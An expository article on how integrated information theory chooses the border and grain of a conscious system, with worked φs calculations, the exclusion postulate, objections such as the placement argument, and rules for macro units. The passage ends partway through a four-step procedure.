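# How integrated information theory chooses the grain and borders of a conscious system, in machines and in brains

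## What has to be chosen, and the theory in brief

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of what consciousness is and which physical systems have it. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004, and he and his collaborators have revised it several times since. Tononi started with experience, whereas most theories of consciousness start with the brain or behaviour and look for whatever produces experience. He listed the properties that every experience seems to have, then worked out what a physical system would need to account for them. The result is a set of mathematical conditions that in principle apply to any physical system, including a brain, a circuit or a stone.

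To apply them, though, someone has to specify the system. A brain can be described as molecules, as neurons and the synapses that join them, as minicolumns (narrow groups of densely connected neurons in the cortex), or as regions with different jobs. None of these descriptions is wrong. There is also no single natural timescale for describing a brain, since an ion channel opens and shuts far faster than a person responds to a sound.

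A desktop computer presents the same difficulty in a simpler form. We can describe its processor as many transistors, as a smaller number of logic gates (circuits whose output depends in a fixed way on their inputs), or as a machine running a spreadsheet. It advances one clock tick at a time, but recalculating the spreadsheet once may take millions of ticks.

The question "Is this system conscious?" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the system's border, the grain of its units and the grain of time. The border determines whether "the brain" includes the brainstem and the cerebellum, or whether "the computer" includes its memory, its power supply and the other machines on its network. The units inside the border might be molecules or cells in a brain, or transistors or gates in a computer. For the grain of time, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic units*, describe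 a choice between a unit's state over a millisecond, over a hundred milliseconds and over a full second.

Whether a system counts as conscious can depend on the choice of grain and border. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* applies an earlier version of the theory to a digital camera's sensor, an array of photodiodes (tiny light detectors) that have no effect on one another. The integrated information is zero if the border is drawn around the whole array, but takes the lowest value above zero if it is drawn around a single photodiode. On that version, each photodiode is very faintly conscious and the sensor as a whole is not conscious.

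Larger claims depend on the same choices. Tononi and Boly (2025), in *Integrated Information Theory*, hold that present-day computers might do everything people do without experiencing anything, and that the theory's conditions already prove that computers and people would differ in experience. Such a proof has to cover every border and grain that could be used to describe the machine.

Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016) argue in *Can the macro beat the micro?* that a coarse description of a system can have more causal power, by their measure, than the finest description of the same system. If so, we can't choose the finest description just because every coarser one follows from it. According to IIT, at most one of the overlapping descriptions picks out a conscious system, and a calculation determines which.

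People often use "the mechanism of consciousness" to mean the whole physical system that is conscious. In IIT, that system is called a *complex*, and a "mechanism" is any subset of its units that has its own cause and effect within the complex. A complex of a hundred neurons could contain a great many mechanisms, none of which would be a separate conscious thing.

### From experience to physical requirements

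*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, by Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), sets out the current version of the theory in full. It starts from the fact that experience exists, which nobody can doubt without having the experience of doubting. The physical counterpart of this existence is *cause-effect power*, the ability both to change the state of something else and to be changed by something else. Having only one of these abilities is not enough.

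Integrated information theory starts with the existence of experience and adds five properties that its proponents consider true of every conceivable experience. They call these properties axioms and the matching physical requirements postulates.

| Property | In experience | In the physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | An experience exists for itself, not for an onlooker. | The system must make a difference to itself. Its effects on other things do not count. |
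| Information | It is this experience and not some other one. | In its present state the system must single out one particular cause and one particular effect within itself. |
| Integration | It is a whole. Nobody sees the left and right halves of a room as two separate experiences. | The system must single out that cause and effect as a whole, so that any way of cutting it into parts loses something. |
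| Exclusion | It is definite. The visual field stops short of the back of the head. | The units must form a definite set, at a definite grain. |
| Composition | It has structure: a hand, a book, the hand lying on the book. | Subsets of the units must have causes and effects of their own, and these can overlap. |

A property belongs on this list only if an experience without it is inconceivable. Someone who tries to imagine an experience without unity ends up imagining two experiences, each unified. By contrast, people can conceive of experiences without a sense of self, spatial extent or the flow of time, and Albantakis and colleagues add that dreams, meditation and drugs sometimes cause such experiences. The list therefore excludes space, time and selfhood, however common they are.

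The theory's developers call the step from the middle column to the right-hand one an inference to a good explanation, not a deduction. Epiphenomenalists could refuse it at the very start. They hold that experiences exist and have causes but never cause anything, so, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they would deny that existing requires the power to produce effects. Exclusion deserves a closer look than the other axioms because the rules for choosing a conscious system's border and grain both depend on it. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated information theory*, accept it as a reasonable assumption but remark that, unlike the other axioms, it is not obvious from introspection. That is a real weakness, since the axioms are supposed to be beyond doubt.

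### Units, states and the table of transitions

The terms *unit* and *state* in the table's physical column have exact meanings. A unit is anything that an experimenter can put into a chosen state and then observe. Mass, charge and material have no further role in IIT, so two units with the same causes and effects count as alike even if one is a cell and the other a circuit.

The finest units that anyone could manipulate and observe are *micro units*, which have exactly two states, on and off. Marshall and colleagues argue that a unit with three states would need something inside it to distinguish the second state from the third, so it would not be the finest unit. Time also comes in smallest steps, called updates. At each update, every unit takes on a new state with a probability that depends on the state of the system just before.

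To learn those probabilities, an experimenter has to intervene. *Glossary of IIT Terms* (Grasso, Juel and colleagues, 2024) describes an ideal procedure in which the experimenter repeatedly puts the system into each of its possible states and records how often each possible next state follows. The resulting table is the *transition probability matrix* (TPM), and all of IIT's mathematics starts from it.

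Marshall and colleagues use a pair of units, A and B, that is small enough to work out by hand. Each unit's chance of being on after the next update is 0.05 if both units are off, 0.05 if only it is on, 0.06 if only its neighbour is on, and 0.95 if both are on. Given the present state, the units update independently, so the chance of any joint outcome is the product of the two units' individual chances. If both are on, for instance, the chance that both stay on is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Calculating the other cases the same way gives the full table of transition probabilities.

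| State the experimenter sets | Next: both off | Next: only A on | Next: only B on | Next: both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |
| Only A on | 0.8930 | 0.0470 | 0.0570 | 0.0030 |
| Only B on | 0.8930 | 0.0570 | 0.0470 | 0.0030 |
| Both on | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.9025 |

Each row adds up to 1. The second and fourth numbers in the top row add up to 0.05, which is the chance the rule gives for A coming on when both units start off.

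Setting the pair's states works much better than watching it run undisturbed. Left alone, the pair would have both units on in only about one update in forty, so the bottom row would take a long time to fill. IIT also gives the four starting states equal weight, however rarely they occur in practice, because the theory concerns what the system can do, and how often each state occurs depends partly on outside input.

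We can now read cause-effect power off the numbers. The chance that both units will be on next is about 0.23 averaged over the four rows, but 0.90 if both are on now, so the present state affects what follows. The present state also depends on what came before. If both units are on now, and the four earlier states were equally likely to begin with, the chance that both were on one update ago is about 0.99.

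The same pair shows why the choice of border matters. If the border surrounds only A, B becomes a *background unit*, and its actual state forms the context in which A operates. When B is off, A has a 0.05 chance of being on next, whether it is on or off now, so A has no effect on its own next state. When B is on, that chance is 0.06 if A is off now and 0.95 if A is on, so A has a large effect on its own next state. A's effect on itself therefore depends on B, even though B is outside the border.

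The table also depends on the grain of time. If we look only at every second update, the chance that a pair with both units on will have both on at the next look drops from 0.90 to 0.81. Coarser units change the table too, since an observer who recorded only whether both units were on would have two rows instead of four. Each choice yields a different table from the same two units, and IIT's calculation has to run on one of them.

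### Two quantities, φs and Φ

IIT has two main quantities with easily confused symbols. The first, *system integrated information* (φs, pronounced "system phi"), measures how much a candidate system, meaning any set of units under test, specifies its own cause and effect as a whole, beyond what its parts specify. ("Specify" here means raising the probability of one particular state, as the state "both on" does above.) To find φs, one cuts the system into parts in every permitted way and takes the cut that makes the least difference. A complex is a set of units with a higher φs than every set that overlaps it, including sets at other grains.

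*Structure integrated information*, written Φ and pronounced "big phi", is calculated only after the complex is known, by examining the subsets within it. A subset together with its cause and its effect forms a *distinction*, and overlaps among the causes and effects of distinctions form *relations*. Each distinction and relation has its own amount of integrated information, and Φ is the sum. Tononi and his collaborators identify the pattern of distinctions and relations with what the experience is like, and Φ with how much consciousness there is. Barrett and colleagues would prefer several numbers to one, because they think states of consciousness differ along more than one dimension.

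The two quantities also grow at very different rates. According to Tononi and Boly, a complex of n two-state units can have at most 2ⁿ − 1 distinctions and 2^(2ⁿ − 1) − 1 relations. Two units therefore allow up to 3 distinctions and 7 relations, while five allow up to 31 distinctions and more than two billion relations. As a result, Φ can become very large while φs, which concerns a single cut through a single system, stays modest.

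The theory uses only φs to choose borders and grain. A set of units ruled out because an overlapping set has higher φs would not be conscious, even if unfolding it revealed a large Φ. Summaries of the theory sometimes blur this. Barrett and colleagues, for example, write that the right grain maximises both φs and Φ, whereas the rule Marshall and colleagues published uses φs alone.

### A disputed theory, still under revision

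Researchers disagree sharply about IIT. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2025 exchange in *Nature Neuroscience* between critics writing as "IIT-Concerned", Tononi and colleagues, and the neuroscientists Alex Gomez-Marin and Anil Seth. Barrett's group, which includes Seth, credits the theory with real achievements but concludes that Φ is not well defined for real physical systems and that nobody has computed it for one.

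The mathematics is also newer than the theory. Drafts of the rule for grain were circulating by 2024, but Marshall and colleagues did not publish it in full until 15 April 2026. Eleven days earlier, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi (2026) had changed the definition of φs in *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*. They argued that a system whose next state is certain has no alternatives, and so cannot make a difference to itself. A single unit that always copies its own state has a φs of 1 under the 2023 formula, the most that one unit can have, but zero under the new formula. Marshall and colleagues used the 2023 formula in their examples of grain, although they chose units with some randomness so that alternatives were always available.

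## How the border of a conscious system is chosen

Borders are easiest to explain with the grain held fixed. Suppose a network's units and updates are settled, and we know its transition probability matrix and the state of every unit. Every nonempty subset of the units is a candidate system, so a network of eight units has 255 candidates. Under IIT, the candidate with the highest φs is a complex, and the search then repeats among the remaining units.

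The formulas below come from Albantakis and colleagues (2023). The 2026 amendment changes some of the values but not the order of the steps.

### Setting the surroundings aside

To find the candidate's effects, we leave the background units outside it in their actual states and read off how the candidate behaves.

Causes are harder, because the present state of the network does not determine exactly what state the background units were in one update ago. Albantakis and colleagues first treat all past states as equally likely, then weight each by the probability that it would have led to the present state of the whole network. *System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the current way of calculating φs, held the background units fixed for both causes and effects. Albantakis and colleagues still list the treatment of background units among the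 choices open to revision.

### Finding the cause and effect

The next step is to find which earlier state and which later state the candidate specifies. For this IIT uses a quantity called *intrinsic information* (ii). Let s be the candidate's present state, e a possible next state and c a possible previous state. Then:

ii(effect) = p(e | s) × log₂[ p(e | s) / p(e) ]

ii(cause) = p(c | s) × log₂[ p(s | c) / p(s) ]

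The upright bar means "given". In the upper formula, p(e | s) is the chance that the candidate moves to e after an experimenter sets it to s, and p(e) is that chance averaged over every state the experimenter could have set. In the lower formula, p(s | c) is the chance that c leads to s, and p(s) is that chance averaged over all possible previous states. p(c | s) is the chance that the candidate was in c one update ago, given that it is in s now and that all previous states were equally likely to begin with. The candidate specifies the e and the c with the highest intrinsic information.

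Each formula multiplies a logarithm, called *informativeness*, by the factor in front of it, called *selectivity*. Informativeness measures how far a probability rises above chance. Selectivity is large only if the probability is concentrated on one state. A reliable unit raises informativeness, and a noisy unit lowers selectivity.

Marshall, Grasso and colleagues show how much noise can lower a system's intrinsic information. In their example, four fully reliable units, each with its own rule for responding to the others, have an intrinsic information of 4. If one unit goes into the expected state with a probability of only 0.6, the system's value falls to 0.6 × log₂(0.6 ÷ 1/16), or just under 2. Three reliable units could reach 3, so leaving out a noisy unit can raise a set's intrinsic information.

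Noise also matters more as a system grows. If each unit has a 0.98 probability of taking its most likely next state, the probability that all of them do so is 0.89 for six units and 0.13 for a hundred. Albantakis and colleagues conclude that a large complex needs very reliable units, and they argue that cortical neurons come close to this when conditions around them are steady.

### Cutting the system

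A set of units could have a lot of intrinsic information and still be two separate systems. To test for this, we cut the set into parts. Cutting a connection means replacing its signal with noise, so the receiving unit behaves as if the sender were equally likely to be on or off.

Write e* and c* for the effect and cause that the candidate specifies, and p_cut for a probability recalculated after the cut. The loss is then:

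φ(effect) = p(e* | s) × log₂[ p(e* | s) / p_cut(e* | s) ]

φ(cause) = p(c* | s) × log₂[ p(s | c*) / p_cut(s | c*) ]

A negative result counts as zero. The integrated information across that cut is the smaller of the two values. This is because, according to IIT, a system must have both a cause and an effect to exist, and it exists only as much as the weaker of the two allows.

A cut can sever what a part receives without severing what it sends, or the reverse. If a unit receives signals from the rest of a candidate system but sends none back, cutting its outputs changes nothing, and the candidate's φs is zero. So no complex of several units can include a sensor that only sends signals inward or an output device that only receives them.

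A system can usually be cut in many ways, and comparing the losses directly would favor cuts that sever few connections, which tend to do less damage. Albantakis and colleagues therefore divide each loss by the number of connections the cut could sever, counting every possible connection whether or not it exists. That number is also the largest loss the cut could produce. The cut with the smallest ratio is the *minimum partition*, and φs is the loss across that cut before the division.

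The minimum partition tends to run where connections are weak. Marshall, Grasso and colleagues compared three ways of connecting four units. The φs was 0.34 when strong connections ran all the way round, 0.06 when one unit was loosely attached to a group of three, and 0.15 when the units formed two close pairs. The researchers call the weak places in the last two networks *fault lines*.

### Eight units and three complexes

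The same paper illustrates the whole procedure with a network of eight units, A to H. Units A to E form a cluster. Each takes a strong input from one other member (weight 0.45), a moderate input from another (0.225) and weak inputs from the remaining two (0.1 each). The strong connections run in a ring, from A to B to C to D to E and back to A. F depends mostly on its own previous state (0.769), and G and H depend mostly on each other (also 0.769). Nearly all the other connections have a weight of about 0.03.

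A unit's chance of being on is 1/(1 + exp(−k × x)), where x is the weighted sum of its inputs, each counted as +1 if on and −1 if off. The constant k sets how reliable the unit is. It is 2 for the first six units and 0.2 for G and H, which makes G and H very noisy.

The φs of F can be calculated by hand. When all eight units are off, F has a 0.881 chance of staying off. If F were on and the others off, its chance of turning off would be 0.254. Averaged over F's two possible states, the chance that F is off after the next update is therefore 0.568. The only connection to cut is the one from F to itself, and cutting it leaves F with that average. On the effect side, the loss is 0.881 × log₂(0.881/0.568), or about 0.56. On the cause side, the chance that F was off one update ago is 0.881/(0.881 + 0.254), or 0.776, and multiplying this by the same logarithm gives 0.49. φs is the smaller of the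 two values, 0.49, which matches the figure Marshall, Grasso and colleagues report.

Calculating φs for the pair G and H takes an extra step because its possible cuts tie. Each unit has a 0.550 chance of staying off, which falls to 0.511 if noise replaces its partner's signal. Cutting both directions lowers the chance that both stay off from 0.302 to 0.262. The resulting loss, taken as the smaller of the cause and effect values, is 0.06. Cutting only one direction loses half as much but severs half as many connections, so the loss per connection is the same. The rule for ties is to use the cut with the larger total loss, which makes φs 0.06 instead of 0.03. This choice doesn't move the border, because neither G nor H alone comes close to either value.

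Once we have φs for all the candidates, we can pick out the complexes one round at a time.

| Round | Candidates left | Highest φs | Units in the complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 255 | 0.49 | F |
| 2 | 127 | 0.12 | A, B, C, D, E |
| 3 | 3 | 0.06 | G, H |

Choosing F rules out every other candidate that contains F, and choosing the cluster rules out every other candidate that contains any of its five members. F and the cluster's members still act as background for the remaining units.

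Adding B, C, D and E to A one at a time shows why the cluster stops at five. Intrinsic information rises at every step, but φs stays low until E is added. Without E, A receives no strong input from inside the set, so a cut through A's inputs severs only weaker connections. Adding E closes the ring and gives A a strong input, so the same cut now severs a strong connection.

Adding F to the five units creates a new weak point. F's outputs to the cluster are so weak that replacing them with noise hardly changes anything, and by the formulas above the φs of the six units is below 0.03, compared with 0.12 for the five. The border therefore falls where removing a unit and adding one both make the system easier to cut.

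F has the highest φs in the network even though it is a single unit and can support only one distinction, so a high φs does not indicate a rich experience. Albantakis and colleagues describe six units that copy one another around a ring and form a complex with a φs of 1.74 but a Φ of only 7.65. Six units in a denser, more varied network also form a single complex, but its Φ is 11,452.

### The argument for a single border

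So far we have a recipe. The reason for following it is the *exclusion postulate*, the requirement of definiteness. The argument runs as follows.

1. Every experience is definite. It has certain contents, no fewer and no more.
2. The physical system that accounts for a definite experience must consist of a definite set of units.
3. If several overlapping sets could qualify, the one that exists as a conscious system is the one with the highest φs.
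4. Two complexes therefore never share a unit.

Barrett and colleagues understand the exclusion axiom to mean that an experience has limits and that no other experience, with either more or less content, occurs at the same time. Few people would dispute the first claim, but Barrett and colleagues think the second is not obvious from introspection.

Introspection can't settle how many overlapping experiences a brain supports. Suppose that a person's brain minus one neuron also supported an experience, nearly identical to the person's own. Neither subject would notice the other, and each would find its own experience definite, so the definiteness of an experience doesn't show that it is the only one.

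The step from a definite experience to a definite set of units depends on IIT's claim that an experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects. In a five-unit network that Albantakis and colleagues analysed, disabling one unit, so that it could no longer change state, shrank the complex to four units and lowered Φ from 22.26 to 3.35. When the unit was switched off but could still come on again, all five stayed in the complex. If one unit can change the structure that much, and the structure is the experience, a vague border would make the experience vague too. Someone who rejects the identity lacks this reason for an exact border, and could hold that a definite experience depends on a patch of cortex with blurred edges.

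Choosing the set with the highest φs rests on IIT's *principle of maximal existence*: "what exists is what exists the most". Albantakis and colleagues offer the principle as a good explanation and do not claim to prove it. They reason that if a set exists as a single thing because its φs is maximal, then every overlapping set with a lower φs is ruled out for the same reason.

The weakest step in the argument is the exclusion of lower-ranked candidates. Ranking shows which candidate has the highest φs, but it takes a further assumption to conclude that the others do not exist as conscious systems at all. One of Albantakis and colleagues' networks has six units with a φs of 0.15. Under IIT, the six are not a conscious system, because four of them have a φs of 0.27 by themselves. Yet the noisy pair G and H counts as a conscious system, even though it is less integrated than the six by IIT's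 own measure, with a φs of only 0.06, because nothing that overlaps the pair has a higher φs.

The alternatives also have problems. If every set with a φs above zero were conscious, one head would contain an enormous number of overlapping minds, most of them almost the same. That is not contradictory, but it is hard to believe, and it would not settle which set is the person. A minimum score for consciousness would reduce their number, but someone would have to choose the score, and sets above it could still overlap. Taking the maximum avoids the overlaps and requires no chosen threshold. This makes the rule attractive, but that is weaker support than the axioms are supposed to provide.

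### When two candidates tie

Because the rule depends on a unique maximum, it needs a way to handle ties. If two tied sets share no units, both can be complexes. If they overlap, Marshall, Grasso and colleagues treat neither as definite, remove both and continue the search among the remaining candidates.

Three identical units, A, B and C, could be connected symmetrically, so that all three pairs have the same φs and every other candidate has less. Because they tie, all three pairs are ruled out. The next candidate might be the full trio or the individual units, depending on which has the higher φs. If the connection between A and B then becomes slightly stronger, that pair has the highest φs, so it becomes a complex and excludes the trio. The change replaces one conscious system with another, even though it is too small to matter for anything the network does.

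Exact ties should be rare among neurons, since no two are quite alike. They are easier to produce with identical logic gates. Albantakis and colleagues say they may still revise how the theory resolves ties and treats background units.

### Dependence on the surroundings

Exclusion also makes a system's consciousness depend on what lies outside it. Albantakis and colleagues describe a network of three units, A, B and C, in which A and B together have a φs of 0.17, all three have 0.13, and A alone has 0.04. A and B are therefore a complex. If an engineer changed C to respond more strongly to the other two, and this raised the φs of all three above that of the pair, A and B would still respond to their inputs as before, but they would no longer be a conscious system on their own.

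The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued in 2019 that this contradicts IIT's axiom of intrinsicality, which says that an experience exists for itself. If it does, it seems odd that a change to its neighbour could end it. Barrett and colleagues reply that intrinsicality means only that consciousness does not depend on any outside observer's point of view, so outside matter may still affect whether it occurs.

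Their reply removes the contradiction. Brains depend on oxygen from outside, and nobody thinks this makes experience any less the subject's own, but oxygen affects a brain by changing what happens in it. In the example of A, B and C, the change to C affects the pair's status by creating a stronger competitor, and it could do so before anything in the pair changed. Barrett and colleagues' reading allows for this too, but it relies on a weaker sense of "intrinsic" than Mørch had in mind.

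*IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution* (2021) makes a similar objection, called the *placement argument*. In this argument, a conscious system AB has an exact copy, AB*, that is part of a larger system with more integrated information. By exclusion, AB* is not conscious, although AB is. Exact copies ought to share all their intrinsic properties, so consciousness can't be intrinsic. AB* would also be what philosophers call a zombie, a physical duplicate of a conscious being but without experience.

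Supporters of IIT can deny that AB and AB* are duplicates, on the grounds that only AB has intrinsic existence. Matteo Grasso and Tononi have confirmed that this is their view. The paper responds that the argument then applies to existence instead of consciousness, because whether AB exists in IIT's full sense now depends on where someone puts it. Supporters can accept that conclusion, but it is surprising for a theory in which the basic kind of existence is existence for oneself.

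A note in the same paper raises a timing problem. Suppose the change that creates the larger system happens one light second away. If AB's status changed at once, a distant event would make a real difference to AB a second before any physical influence could arrive. A partial answer is that a system spread over such a distance could only interact with itself slowly, so its updates would have to last at least a second. But exclusion also applies between systems with updates of different lengths, so a slow system could still exclude a fast one, and it remains unclear when it would do so.

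### A nation of people

A nation is a hard case for any theory that explains consciousness by how parts interact, because its citizens exchange information, respond to one another and sometimes act together. We can also imagine a nation in which each person acts as one neuron, phoning others according to fixed rules, so that the pattern of calls matches the pattern of signals in a brain. If consciousness required only the right pattern of activity, it would be hard to deny that this nation was conscious.

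According to IIT, a nation could be conscious as a whole only if its φs exceeded that of the most integrated brain in it. The nation overlaps the brain of every citizen, so the nation and a citizen can't both be complexes. If even one citizen's brain has a higher φs, that citizen's complex excludes the whole nation. The remaining citizens, as a group, would then need a higher φs than the most integrated brain among them, and so on.

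An ordinary nation would probably not be chosen as a conscious system in any round of the search. Connections within a brain are dense, while speech and writing carry very little by comparison, so any two people are only weakly integrated with each other. Even if whole people were treated as the units, the nation and its citizens could not both be conscious, because exclusion also applies across grains.

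This result agrees with what most people believe about nations, and it follows from a general rule that has no special clause about people. However, it is only an estimate.

Suppose engineers connected people's brains directly, adding channels a few at a time. The group's φs might rise slowly until it passed that of its most integrated member. Under the same rule, every member's separate experience would then end, and a single group experience would replace them. The last channel could be a minor addition, and the members might go on talking and working much as they had a moment earlier. Without exclusion, the group's mind could exist alongside the members' minds. Anyone who finds the sudden loss of the individual minds incredible has a reason to doubt the principle of maximal existence, even if they accept the rest of IIT.

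### Complexes everywhere, most of them tiny

The search for complexes continues after finding the large ones, because the leftover units usually form small complexes of their own. In a six-unit network where every signal has to pass through one central unit, Albantakis and colleagues found one complex of two units and four complexes of one unit each. They suggest that a brain could be similar, with one large complex, mainly towards the back of the cortex, and many small ones elsewhere.

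The procedure divides all the matter in the world into complexes that never overlap. Barrett and colleagues describe this as a tiling of space and time, in which every piece of matter belongs to exactly one complex at any moment and the borders shift as matter moves and interacts. Nearly all of these complexes would have minimal experience, and Tononi and his collaborators call them "ontological dust". A stone, for example, would not be conscious as a whole, though its smallest parts might be.

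This is a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness exists more or less everywhere. Barrett and colleagues do not think it counts against IIT, and they suggest calling the dust "proto-consciousness" to keep "consciousness" for structures at least minimally comparable to a waking human experience. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2023), in *Upper bounds for integrated information*, emphasise that the Φ of a large complex could exceed that of the dust by a factor far beyond ordinary astronomical numbers, because the highest possible Φ grows faster than exponentially with the number of units. Systems with fault lines, noisy units or many states that lead to the same result break up into small complexes, whose Φ is necessarily very low.

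The formulas still allow gaps in the tiling. A unit with no influence on its own next state has a φs of zero by itself. If it also lies outside every loop of connections, any larger set that contains it has a φs of zero too, so the unit belongs to no complex. Such units may exist in nature. *IIT's Scientific Counter-Revolution* quotes an objection from physics that an electron's charge does not repel the electron itself. If the smallest units of matter have no effect on themselves, a solitary one would not be a complex, even of the minimal kind called dust.

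## How the grain of its units is chosen

Every search for borders starts from a list of units. In the eight-unit network, the units were defined in advance as A to H, all updating together. In a brain, the units still have to be chosen, and each possible list would give different candidate systems with different values of φs.

IIT compares candidate systems at every grain together, and a complex must have a higher φs than any set that overlaps it, so one comparison settles both border and grain. This only works if there are limits on what counts as a coarse unit. Without them, a grouping could make two unconnected systems look like one. In *Intrinsic units*, Marshall and colleagues set out those limits. They call the units that make up a complex, at whatever grain gives the highest φs, its *intrinsic units*.

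### What a macro unit consists of

A *macro unit* is a coarser unit built from several micro units, several updates, or both. Defining one means specifying four things.

| What to specify | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Constituents | The finer units that it consists of | Neurons A and B |
| Update grain (τ) | How many micro updates together fix one of its states | Three updates |
| Mapping | The rule that turns the constituents' recent states into on or off | On if A and B were both on in at least two of the three updates |
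| Share of the background | Units outside the complex that may relay this macro unit's signals | Neuron C, which passes signals from A to other units |

A macro unit's state always depends on a window of micro updates that ends with the present one. Suppose that over five updates A and B are both on, both on, both off, both off and both on. After the third update, both were on in two of the last three, so the macro unit in the table is on. After the fourth and fifth, both were on in only one of the last three, so it is off. Because the window moves forward one micro update at a time, a macro unit with a long update grain can still change state at any micro update. The transition probability matrix, however, gives the probability of each state over the next full window, which shares no updates with the present window.

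The share of the background matters only when the update grain is longer than one micro update. Within a single update, a signal has no time to pass through a third unit. Over two updates, it can go from unit A in the complex, through unit C outside the border, to another unit in the complex.

Macro units can also be built in layers, from intermediate *meso units* that are coarser than micro units but finer than the final macro unit. If a meso unit's state covers four micro updates and a macro unit's state covers two meso updates, the macro unit has an update grain of eight micro updates.

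The units of a complex don't all need to have the same grain. A complex could contain one macro unit of four neurons, another of two, and a single neuron, each with its own update grain. IIT requires only that the units together maximise the φs of the complex. So the grain of consciousness in the brain could be a mixture of neurons and minicolumns.

### Why a macro unit has only two states

The example in the table discards information. A finer description could record whether none, one or both of the neurons were on, giving the macro unit three states. Marshall and colleagues do not allow this. They argue, as they do for micro units, that a third state would need machinery inside the unit. The cuts used to measure integration at the macro level run only between macro units, so no cut could test that machinery, but its power would still count towards the φs of the coarse system.

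The hidden power could be large. A two-state unit has a φs of at most 1 under the 2023 formula, but a sixteen-state unit that always keeps its present state would have a φs of log₂ 16, or 4. Four two-state cells that each keep their own state and never interact have sixteen joint states, so if we called them one unit, that unit would also have a φs of 4. Adding more cells would raise the value without limit.

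The ban applies to the units from which IIT builds a complex, so experimenters can still describe a neuron by its firing rate or voltage. But under IIT, the ban means that if a change in a neuron's firing rate or timing leaves its macro unit in the same state, the change can't affect what the person experiences, even if it has clear effects elsewhere in the brain.

### Something out of nothing

Even with a limit on the number of states, unrelated units can be grouped together. Marshall and colleagues illustrate the problem with four micro units in a square, all off. Each unit has a 0.05 chance of being on after the next update. That chance rises by 0.05 if the unit is already on, and by 0.6 if its horizontal neighbour is on. Vertical neighbours have no effect on each other at first.

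This square is two separate systems, a top row and a bottom row, and no signal ever passes between them. If someone grouped each column into a macro unit, the left and right columns would influence each other strongly through the horizontal connections, and the four units would look like one system with two interacting parts.

To prevent this, IIT calculates φs for the proposed unit itself, treating its constituents as a candidate system. The results depend on how much more likely a unit is to be on when its vertical neighbour is on.

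| Rise due to the vertical neighbour | φs of one unit | φs of a vertical pair | Can the pair be a macro unit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.024 | 0 | No |
| 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.005 | No |
| 0.25 | 0.023 | About 0.17 | Yes |

The figures in the bottom row follow from the 2023 formulas, which also reproduce the paper's values of 0.024 and 0.005.

The value for one unit in the top row comes from the cause side. On the effect side, the unit has a 0.95 chance of staying off, against an average of 0.925 over its two possible states, which gives 0.037. On the cause side, the chance that the unit was off one update ago is only 0.52, since it could easily have been on and then switched off. This low selectivity reduces the value to 0.024.

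The vertical pair in the middle row is very slightly integrated, but it does not qualify as a macro unit because each of its members has a higher φs alone. If any φs above zero were enough, two units joined by a vanishingly weak connection could form a macro unit.

The requirement is relative, so a group with a low φs can still qualify. The pair A and B whose transition table has four rows also has a φs of 0.005 when both units are off, but it can form a macro unit because neither A nor B has any φs alone in that state. The 2026 change to the definition of φs doesn't change this result. Mayner and colleagues varied the 0.05 in the pair's rule from 0 to 0.5, adjusting the other chances to match, and the pair qualified throughout.

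### Irreducible within, but not without

A proposed unit must be what Marshall and colleagues call *maximally irreducible within*. Its constituents together must have a φs that is above zero and higher than that of any valid system that could be built from the same micro units and background share, at the same update grain or a shorter one. The comparison includes systems of meso units as well as smaller sets of micro units.

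A unit's constituents do not need to have a higher φs than larger sets or sets that only partly overlap them. If they did, no complex could contain a macro unit alongside other units. The constituents would need a higher φs than the complex, but the complex must have a higher φs than every set that overlaps it, including those constituents.

Among the sets of admissible units, the intrinsic units are the set that forms the system with the highest φs, by the same principle of maximal existence that fixes the border. A group of five neurons might be more integrated than four of them, but the four might still form one unit of the complex because that grouping gives the complex a higher φs. The mapping from the neurons' states to the unit's state also depends on the φs of the whole complex, so in one complex a group of neurons might count as "on" when any of them fires, and in another only when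 all of them fire.

Because φs also depends on the present state, the best grouping or mapping could in principle change from moment to moment. The rule therefore does not guarantee that the human brain has a fixed grain, and whether it does would have to be learned by studying brains.

### Why the 2018 rule changed

An earlier version of the theory dealt with the same danger differently. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) used macro units whose inner parts are hidden, so that only their inputs and outputs matter. Such a unit could have two or more states but could send its output from only one micro unit, and all the macro units in a system shared one update grain.

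The 2018 rule had no separate φs test for units. Researchers measured how integrated a system of macro units was by cutting it between *micro* units, and a cut could run through a macro unit. In the square without vertical connections, a cut between the top and bottom rows goes through both columns but severs no connections. The integrated information is therefore zero, which rules out the false system.

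The 2018 rule could already stop people from creating integration by grouping unconnected parts. Marshall and colleagues dropped it because it conflicted with the theory's account of macro units. If a complex consists of macro units from its own perspective, those units have no inner parts from that perspective, so a measure that cuts through them treats the complex as a system of micro units. Under the 2026 rule, the inside of each unit must first pass its own test, and later cuts run only between units.

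The change makes the theory more consistent, but it also introduces a threshold. Under the 2018 rule, a weak spot inside a macro unit could lower the integrated information of the whole system, because the system could be cut there. Under the 2026 rule, a group can be a unit only if its φs is higher than that of any of its parts, and weak spots inside it no longer matter once it meets this condition, even if only barely. A tiny change in one connection could therefore push a group below the threshold, which would remove it from the search and could change the grain of the complex.

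### From the micro table to the macro table

To calculate the φs of a system of macro units, we need a transition probability matrix for them. If we built it by following the micro units through enough updates and translating the results into macro states, we would credit some units with causal power that belongs to others.

Suppose a complex has three macro units, J, K and L, each with an update grain of two micro updates. A signal leaves J, reaches a constituent of K at the first micro update and reaches L at the second. The obvious table of the units' effects on one another would show J affecting L, which counts the constituent's power twice, once for K and once for J, because the constituent carried the signal and its power is already part of K.

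Marshall and colleagues avoid this with a procedure in four steps.

1. **Remove the indirect routes.** To find L's next state, we leave the inputs to L's own constituents intact. The constituents of J and K can act on L directly from their present states, but we replace all *their* inputs with noise, so they can't relay anything. A background unit can relay signals only for the macro unit it belongs to, so we replace its inputs from the other macro units with noise too.
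2. **Work out the sequences.** Multiplying the altered micro probabilities from one update to the next gives the chance of every possible sequence of micro states over the update grain.
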